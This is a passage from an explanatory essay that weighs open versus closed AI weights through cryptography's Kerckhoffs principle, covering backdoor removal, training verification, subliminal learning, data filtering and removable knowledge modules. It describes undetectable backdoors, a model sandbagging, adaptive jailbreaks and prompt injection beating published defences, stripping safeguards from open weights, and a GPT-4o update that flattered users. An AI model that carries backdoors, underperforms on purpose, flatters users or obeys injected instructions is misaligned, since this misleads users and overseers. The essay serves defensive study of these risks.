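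Their starting point is a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 45 can avoid asking for it directly by choosing a random number, such as 60. The user then makes three requests:

1. 27 + 60, which gives 87.
2. 45 − 60, which gives 85, because −15 and 85 are equal modulo 100.
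3. 87 + 85, which gives 72, the correct answer.

Each request has about a 15% chance of hitting an error, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who planted a wrong answer for 27 + 45 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks that question.

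Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning and prove that it removes even undetectable backdoors. The proofs require the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change, to follow a fairly simple rule, such as one that is roughly linear or polynomial, or one from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that writing an essay or giving medical advice follows such a rule. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

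This defence needs only black-box access, so customers of a closed model could use it too. For the tasks it covers, the most reliable protection against a hidden flaw therefore doesn't require published weights.

Other ways to neutralise a backdoor are less dependable. The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, so that a small, precise alteration loses its effect. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the alterations are. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious trainer can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input, so that their average is also wrong. Another option is further training, which exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that some of their black-box undetectable backdoors survive it.

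Their white-box undetectable backdoors and the 2026 backdoor have a more specific remedy, because the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A customer could supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the trainer, and then require proof that the trainer used them correctly. Producing such a proof currently takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. The proofs also help only if the customer already knows how to train the model and is paying for computing power. If the trainer chooses the method and the data, the customer has to check those choices too.

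## Whether training data and code supply the missing reasons

People who download a model's weights usually don't get the materials used to produce them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argued in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that outsiders need those materials too. Writing two months after the technology companies published their letter, the OSI agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and competition. But the weights give users only part of what they need to understand why a model gave a certain answer or whether to trust it. To study the model fully, they also need its training code and either its training data or a detailed account of that data.

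If the OSI is right, the counterpart of a published cipher is a model released with its training data and code. Releasing the weights alone would be like publishing the DES tables without IBM's design criteria.

### What open-source AI requires

Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, the developer of an open-source AI system must release three things:

1. The weights.
2. The complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data.
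3. Enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The information about the data has to cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition "terrible" because it allows developers to keep training data secret. He regards the training data as a neural network's source code, since "it's how the model gets programmed". He suggested calling partly open models "open weights" instead. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, replied in the comments that developers must release all the data they can legally share, and *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* includes the same requirement. The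 OSI exempts data they cannot legally share because it wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law may let developers train on patients' records but not publish them.

The exception matters to reviewers. A good description of a data set may be enough to build a similar model, but a reviewer who suspects that a few hundred documents caused a model's bad behavior needs to see those documents.

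Hall and colleagues point out that security engineers can usually separate a system's design, which they can publish, from the private data that passes through it. A cipher, for example, works the same way whatever messages people send. In AI, design and data are harder to separate because the training data largely determines how the finished model behaves. Publishing the data may expose developers to serious legal and ethical risks, but withholding it leaves out part of the design. Hall and colleagues see no easy solution, since synthetic or anonymised data carries its own risks and even a model released without its training data can leak some of it.

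Hall and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about the measures of success that developers use in training. Reviewers need to know these measures, but people can game a measure once they know it. They know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing a system's details does not in itself make the system less useful.

### Two fully documented releases

*Olmo 3*, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, first released in November 2025. Ai2 published the data and code for each stage of training, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to Ai2, the basic versions perform about as well as some of the best open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus also come with their training data and code.

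Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents a newer release of five models meant for researchers with modest equipment. The models have 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and Ai2 trained them all by the same three-stage method. It also released 1,707 checkpoints, so researchers can see when an ability first appears or restart training from any checkpoint.

These models are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 88 times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3.

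### What researchers can do with the data

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used an early Olmo model to study how models learn and forget facts. They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, which the model could not have encountered in training. They then resumed Olmo's training from saved checkpoints, replacing a small part of its original data with the passages. In one version of the experiment, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 updates apart. In another, ten paraphrases appeared instead, and in a third, the passage appeared only once. After each update, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of a test sentence.

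Each showing raised that probability immediately, but the gain then faded. Each time the number of updates since the last showing doubled, the model lost roughly the same share of the gain. Identical copies produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, so the two ended up about level. Chang and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn rarely mentioned facts because they forget each mention before the next one arrives.

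Chang and colleagues needed more than the weights for this experiment. They chose Olmo because Ai2 had also published its checkpoints, the order of its training data, and its optimizer states, which are the running averages that a training program uses to smooth its updates.

Outsiders can use the same kind of material to track down a fault. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire did this with Olmo 3. The fault arose in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. This stage improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance, and then tested changes to the data. Its method also revealed that Olmo had become more willing to write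 fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, an effect nobody had thought to test for.

Ai2 has an interest in advertising what people do with its models, but the example shows a real advantage. Anyone can search Olmo's training data for the cause of a behavior, whereas only Anthropic could do this when Claude replied in Russian to English prompts. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* also reports that researchers traced Olmo's social reasoning largely to training text rich in dialogue.

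### Checking that the weights match the recipe

This assumes that the published data and code produced the weights. A dishonest developer could publish a clean data set and train on a different one. Readers of the AES proposal can check the S-box by recomputing it in moments. The direct equivalent for a model is to repeat the training and compare the results.

Retraining is affordable only for small models. Ai2 needed about a day on eight high-end chips for the main training stage of the smallest Olmicro model, and about a week on 128 chips for the largest. For an updated version of Olmo 3, it extended a single late stage of training by 21 days on 224 chips.

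Even a faithful rerun may not produce the same weights. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, in a common 16-bit format, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 comes to about 0.2002, but 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 comes to about 0.2012. The chips that train models split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Training can then magnify tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

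A reviewer who reruns the training and gets different weights therefore can't conclude that the developer lied. Comparing the two models' behavior helps somewhat, but they could agree on every test and still respond differently to a trigger that nobody tries.

Researchers are working on both the rounding differences and the amount of computation required. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce a graphics chip's matrix arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, while *OVIG* (2026) proposes checks that tolerate the small differences hardware produces even when the developer is honest. A reviewer can save computation by repeating only parts of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer gives a full record of the training to a data centre that both sides trust, and the data centre reruns selected parts.

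Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a system of this kind on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For every update, it records short fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimizer state. It links these records so that altering one later would break the chain. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check them. If a trainer falsified 500 updates and each had a 1% chance of being checked, the chance that none would be checked is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In tests, the system almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It slowed the training of the largest model by at most 19%.

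The fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program, so the system's security depends partly on obscurity.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid that assumption. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update used the data and weights the developer had committed to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related scheme in which auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs. That could ease the conflict between privacy and openness that Hall and colleagues describe. The obstacle is speed. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights, and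 Kimi K3 has 280,000 times as many.

Some proofs of training establish much less. The one in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that a model's weights reach a claimed score on chosen texts, but not which data produced those weights. People who already have the weights could run the test themselves.

### How much a verified recipe would prove

A verified training run would make a model's weights somewhat like nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, since outsiders could confirm that they came from a stated procedure. But the developer would have had far more freedom in choosing that procedure than the designers of SHA-256 had in choosing square roots. If a developer can include or leave out each of 1,000 documents, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible data sets, and most would look equally innocent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that even reviewers who repeat part of the training may need a separate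 audit to detect maliciously created synthetic data.

The starting weights are easier to deal with. Liu and Sharma's verifier must have them anyway, and a developer could generate them from a public number by a fixed method. Doing so would prevent backdoors that a trainer plants by cheating only in the choice of random numbers.

### What a recipe leaves unexplained

Reviewers may know exactly how a model's weights arose and still not know what the weights do. For example, the training recipe for the small network that adds numbers modulo 113 contains none of the circles, cosines and frequencies that researchers later found in its weights.

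The rule behind the AES S-box explains both where the table came from and why it resists attack. Reviewers can use a training recipe to find out what the developers rewarded, but not which of the many possible ways to earn that reward the model has learned.

This is also the weak point in Schneier's comparison with source code. A programmer can read a line of source code and predict what the compiled program will do, because a compiler has to preserve the code's meaning. A 2024 All Things Open article objects that training data influences a model through patterns, while source code gives explicit instructions. Goodfire's researchers accept that preference data in effect programs a model, but say nobody can understand or debug its implied instructions just by inspecting the data.

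The training data is also too large for a person to read in full. The largest Olmicro model was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 for each of its weights. Reading those tokens at one per second would take about 167,000 years. Reviewers can search the text by computer and understand what they find, which they cannot do with unlabelled weights, but they need to know what to look for.

### Traits that pass through numbers

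In 2025, Cloud and other researchers reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
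3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of Qwen 2.5. Before they trained the student on 10,000 number lists from a teacher told to love wolves, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The figure rose as high as 50.4% when the opening instruction in both training and testing was Qwen's default, which tells the model that it is Qwen. It reached 97.9% when the instruction told the model it was ChatGPT instead. A reviewer could have read every list without finding any reference to a wolf.

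Researchers are still working out how the trait passes from teacher to student. One hypothesis is that making a model more likely to write one word also makes it more likely to write certain unrelated ones, so the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks. Another group found that the effect disappeared when training ignored the places where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers.

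The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to add to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. It also generally depended on using the same opening instruction in training and testing. When they removed Qwen's default instruction for the test, the student's rate of mentioning wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that traits spread this way when developers train a large model from scratch. But it shows that a reviewer can read a data set and miss what a model will learn from it, and could also miss it by testing the student with the wrong opening instruction.

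A record of where the numbers came from would be more useful than the numbers, because it would show that the teacher was instructed to love wolves. The OSI's definition requires developers to explain how they obtained their data, although a malicious developer could omit that instruction. Reviewers with the data and code could still train one copy of the model with the suspicious lists and another without them, but they would notice the difference only if they thought to ask both copies about animals.

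## Whether a model can safely fall into an opponent's hands

Kerckhoffs required that a system do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. A model could meet that requirement even if nobody could explain its weights, because he did not ask that outsiders be able to understand the system.

A captured cipher machine is of little use without the key, because enciphering new messages with it doesn't expose anyone else's. A language model has no such key, so anyone who has the weights can use it. An opponent could use them to attack other people who run the same model, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that their copy will read (prompt injection). The opponent could also get around the model's refusals and use it for something harmful, such as a cyberattack.

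Kerckhoffs's rule is easy to apply to prompt injection, where the attacker knows the system but the victim still controls it. It is harder to apply to misuse, because the attacker then controls the whole system.

### Attackers who know the defence

Machine-learning researchers adopted the rule while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err, such as a doctored picture of a road sign. They kept publishing defences that others soon broke. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites Kerckhoffs and advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows everything about how a defence works. Random testing is a poor substitute for testing against such an attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding that input, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

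Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. The secret can be random numbers that the defender draws afresh for every input, but not a fixed set added to every output, because an attacker can recover those by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) had already proposed a defence with a changeable key. The defender monitors a network's activations for signs of a manipulated input, and the key selects which rule to apply, so the defender can switch rules after an attack.

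Papernot (2018) applied Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design to machine learning in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* and concluded that hiding the model helps little. An insider may leak it. Attackers who can only query the model can train a substitute on its outputs, and inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) puts more weight on secrecy. It notes that publishing a model's architecture and weights makes strictly stronger attacks possible, and that designers of machine-learning systems prefer to hide how their systems work. Both papers can be right, since secrecy may slow an attacker down even if it doesn't make a weak defence sound.

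Researchers who moved on to language models often forgot this lesson. They tested defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting the attack to each one. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Some later work does test against attackers who know the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from such attackers, and it identifies the one defence that the researchers lacked the resources to test this way.

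Nasr and colleagues also accept defences that are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, as with AES. But they would not call a defence secure if an attacker could overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary graphics chips for a day.

### Safeguards in released models

People who hold a model's weights can undo any safeguard built into it with enough further training, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Developers can only hope to make this harder, and so far they have had little success. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them. Removing safeguards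 used to take time and deep expertise, but it became far easier within a few months, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs don't solve the problem either, because people who run their own copy can leave them out.

Built-in refusals therefore fail Kerckhoffs's test. How much this matters depends on what the model can do without them. A model that contains no knowledge useful to an attacker can safely fall into anyone's hands, so some researchers are trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start.

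### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their simplest filter searched for suspicious terms and discarded about 8% of the documents. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

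The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The best safeguards that the team added after training were less than a tenth as resistant. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with the information.

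These figures are small compared with the 550 billion tokens used in the models' original training; 300 million is about one part in 1,800. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, and they note that some attackers may lack the text or the skill.

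They reached a similar result in their own experiments with models that learn patterns in proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion weights.

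Filtering also lacks a guarantee like the bound on trails in AES. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that measuring how much information a model holds about a subject cannot by itself show how slowly it will relearn that subject. Two sets of weights can give the same outputs for every input and still respond to training at different speeds. The proof includes an artificial model that holds no information about a task but learns it in one step.

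They then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. By re-expressing the weights without changing any outputs, they made a filtered model learn its training questions about as well as an unfiltered one. They could also make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own. That may go too far, since their tests lasted only 293 training steps, with three runs per setting. The altered filtered model also still scored lower than the ordinary unfiltered model on questions outside the training set (54% against 60%). But the result shows that an attacker who knows how to re-express the weights may overcome filtering sooner than the original tests suggested.

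Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, it took 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with filtering and suppression, about 20 times as many. A common method of removing knowledge after training raised the number of tokens needed by only about half.

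Encouragingly, the advantage was greater in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about one ten-thousandth of what the model was originally trained on. Suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how to find weaknesses in software.

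### Removable modules

A filtered model is also ignorant when a trusted vaccine researcher needs its help. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to solve this by storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in a part of the network that developers can delete. The company AE Studio carried out the work with Anthropic. The method, called GRAM, has three stages:

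1. Developers add a small group of neurons, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology.
2. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. Training always updates the module but often leaves the general weights unchanged, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module.
3. After training, developers keep the module for trusted users or delete it for everyone else.

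With four modules, each either present or absent, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate training run for each.

The researchers score a model by the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model needs to predict equally well. In a test on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was present and 0.61 on one whose module was absent. A model trained without any stories on the missing topic scored 0.65, presumably because much of predicting a story depends on ordinary English.

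GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. When the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training text, much of the unlabelled sensitive text got through the filter, and the model scored 0.85 on subjects it was supposed to lack. With GRAM the score was 0.60, apparently because unlabelled text on a subject still trained mainly that subject's module.

In further tests on virology, hacking, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject to retrain on, about 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. The method worked on models of up to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of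 the same size on the deleted subjects, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models still knew more about those subjects than smaller ones did. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that none of the company's production models uses GRAM, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

In Anthropic's statement of July 2026, Amodei called this line of research promising for open releases. A developer could publish the general weights and withhold the sensitive modules. This would resemble a cipher more than an ordinary release does, since most of the system would be public and only a small part secret. But a module contains the dangerous knowledge itself. A thief could attach a stolen module to the public model, and the developer could not disable it by making a replacement module.

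### Closed models and stolen weights

The same test is awkward for companies that keep their weights secret. Their weights fail the first condition that Carlini and colleagues set, since developers cannot replace them cheaply. A stolen model also goes on working after its developer has trained a new one, whereas changing a stolen cipher key stops the thief from reading later messages.

The size of the weights does give some protection. An AES-128 key is 16 bytes long, short enough to write on a scrap of paper, while a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up more than a terabyte. Copying that much data takes time, which gives the company a chance to notice, but the size doesn't help once the copy is complete.

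Closed weights do better on the second condition, that attackers can't extract the secret through queries, but they don't fully meet it. Researchers have copied a small network through queries alone, and a competitor may not need the exact weights. In distillation, developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one, which takes much less computing than training from scratch. Amodei believes that Chinese companies have used distillation to come within a few months of the best US models, though not to equal them.

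A thief who had the weights could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, just as anyone can with an open model. The theft might even be more dangerous than an open release. Roland and colleagues describe refusals and filters as layers on top of knowledge that the model still has, so a company that relies on them may leave knowledge in the weights that a careful open developer would have removed. Filtering the training data and using removable modules would therefore make closed models safer too.

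### Is hosting a form of obscurity?

As long as nobody steals the weights, users can reach the model only through the company's safeguards. Some of these safeguards may work only because attackers don't know the details, but hiding the details gives limited protection because attackers can learn by trial and error. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, the simulated attacker is a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. It needs no access to the target model's weights.

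Defenders of hosting can reply that much of what a host does is not obscurity. Casper and colleagues list checks on customers' identity, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of the rules, none of which is possible once people run their own copies. These controls can work even if everyone knows about them, as the limit on PIN guesses for a bank card does. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, but the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, so a thief has only a 0.03% chance of success even if the three-guess rule is public.

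Hosts can use the same kind of limit against people who repeatedly probe a model for weaknesses, while someone with the weights can probe it as often as they like without anyone noticing. Saltzer and Schroeder's military-minded colleagues saw this advantage in making attackers risk detection. A host may also keep its exact monitoring rules secret without breaking Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as it can change them quickly and attackers can't infer them from which requests it blocks.

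The reply is convincing for attackers who have to use the company's service. But it depends on the company keeping its weights secure. A hosted system can remain robust when its design becomes known and still fail completely if someone steals the model. Attackers can also get around identity checks by using other people's accounts or splitting a suspicious task across several.

### Recall and repair

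No system stays free of flaws, so it also matters what people can do after finding one. Users of a broken cipher can agree on another, although the change may take years, as it did with the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The new cipher protects new messages, but not old ones that an enemy has already recorded.

The company that hosts a model can act much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but could not remove copies people already had. Central control has its own risk, however, because it also allowed OpenAI to deliver the faulty update to GPT-4o's users.

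Advocates of open weights reply that the many people who have a model can find and fix its flaws without waiting for the developer. A hospital could correct a fault that matters only to hospitals, and keep using a model that its developer no longer maintains.

But a fix to weights is harder to review than a fix to software. A programmer who repairs a bug may change three lines, and others can read those lines to see why the repair works. Repairing a model usually means training it further on examples of the right behaviour, then publishing either a complete new set of weights or a smaller set of corrections to add to the old ones. Reviewers can't tell from the changed numbers what the repair does, so they have to test the new version for the original fault and for any new ones the training introduced. If the fault came from the training data, as it did in Olmo 3, finding the cause may also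 require that data. Other repairs leave the weights alone and add a filter or an instruction, which users can remove.

The repair then has to reach everyone who uses the model. A host can install it for all customers at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that open-weight fixes depend on each downstream developer choosing to install them. Many of those developers will have adapted the model and would have to repeat that work on the new version. Adapting a model can also accidentally weaken its safeguards, even when the data is harmless, so repeating that work may undo the repair.

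Whether voluntary repair is good enough depends on whom the flaw harms. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug or is easy to trick with hidden instructions, its users have a good reason to install a fix, and open release may help them get one sooner. But if the flaw is that the model will help plan an attack, people who want that help can keep the old copy.
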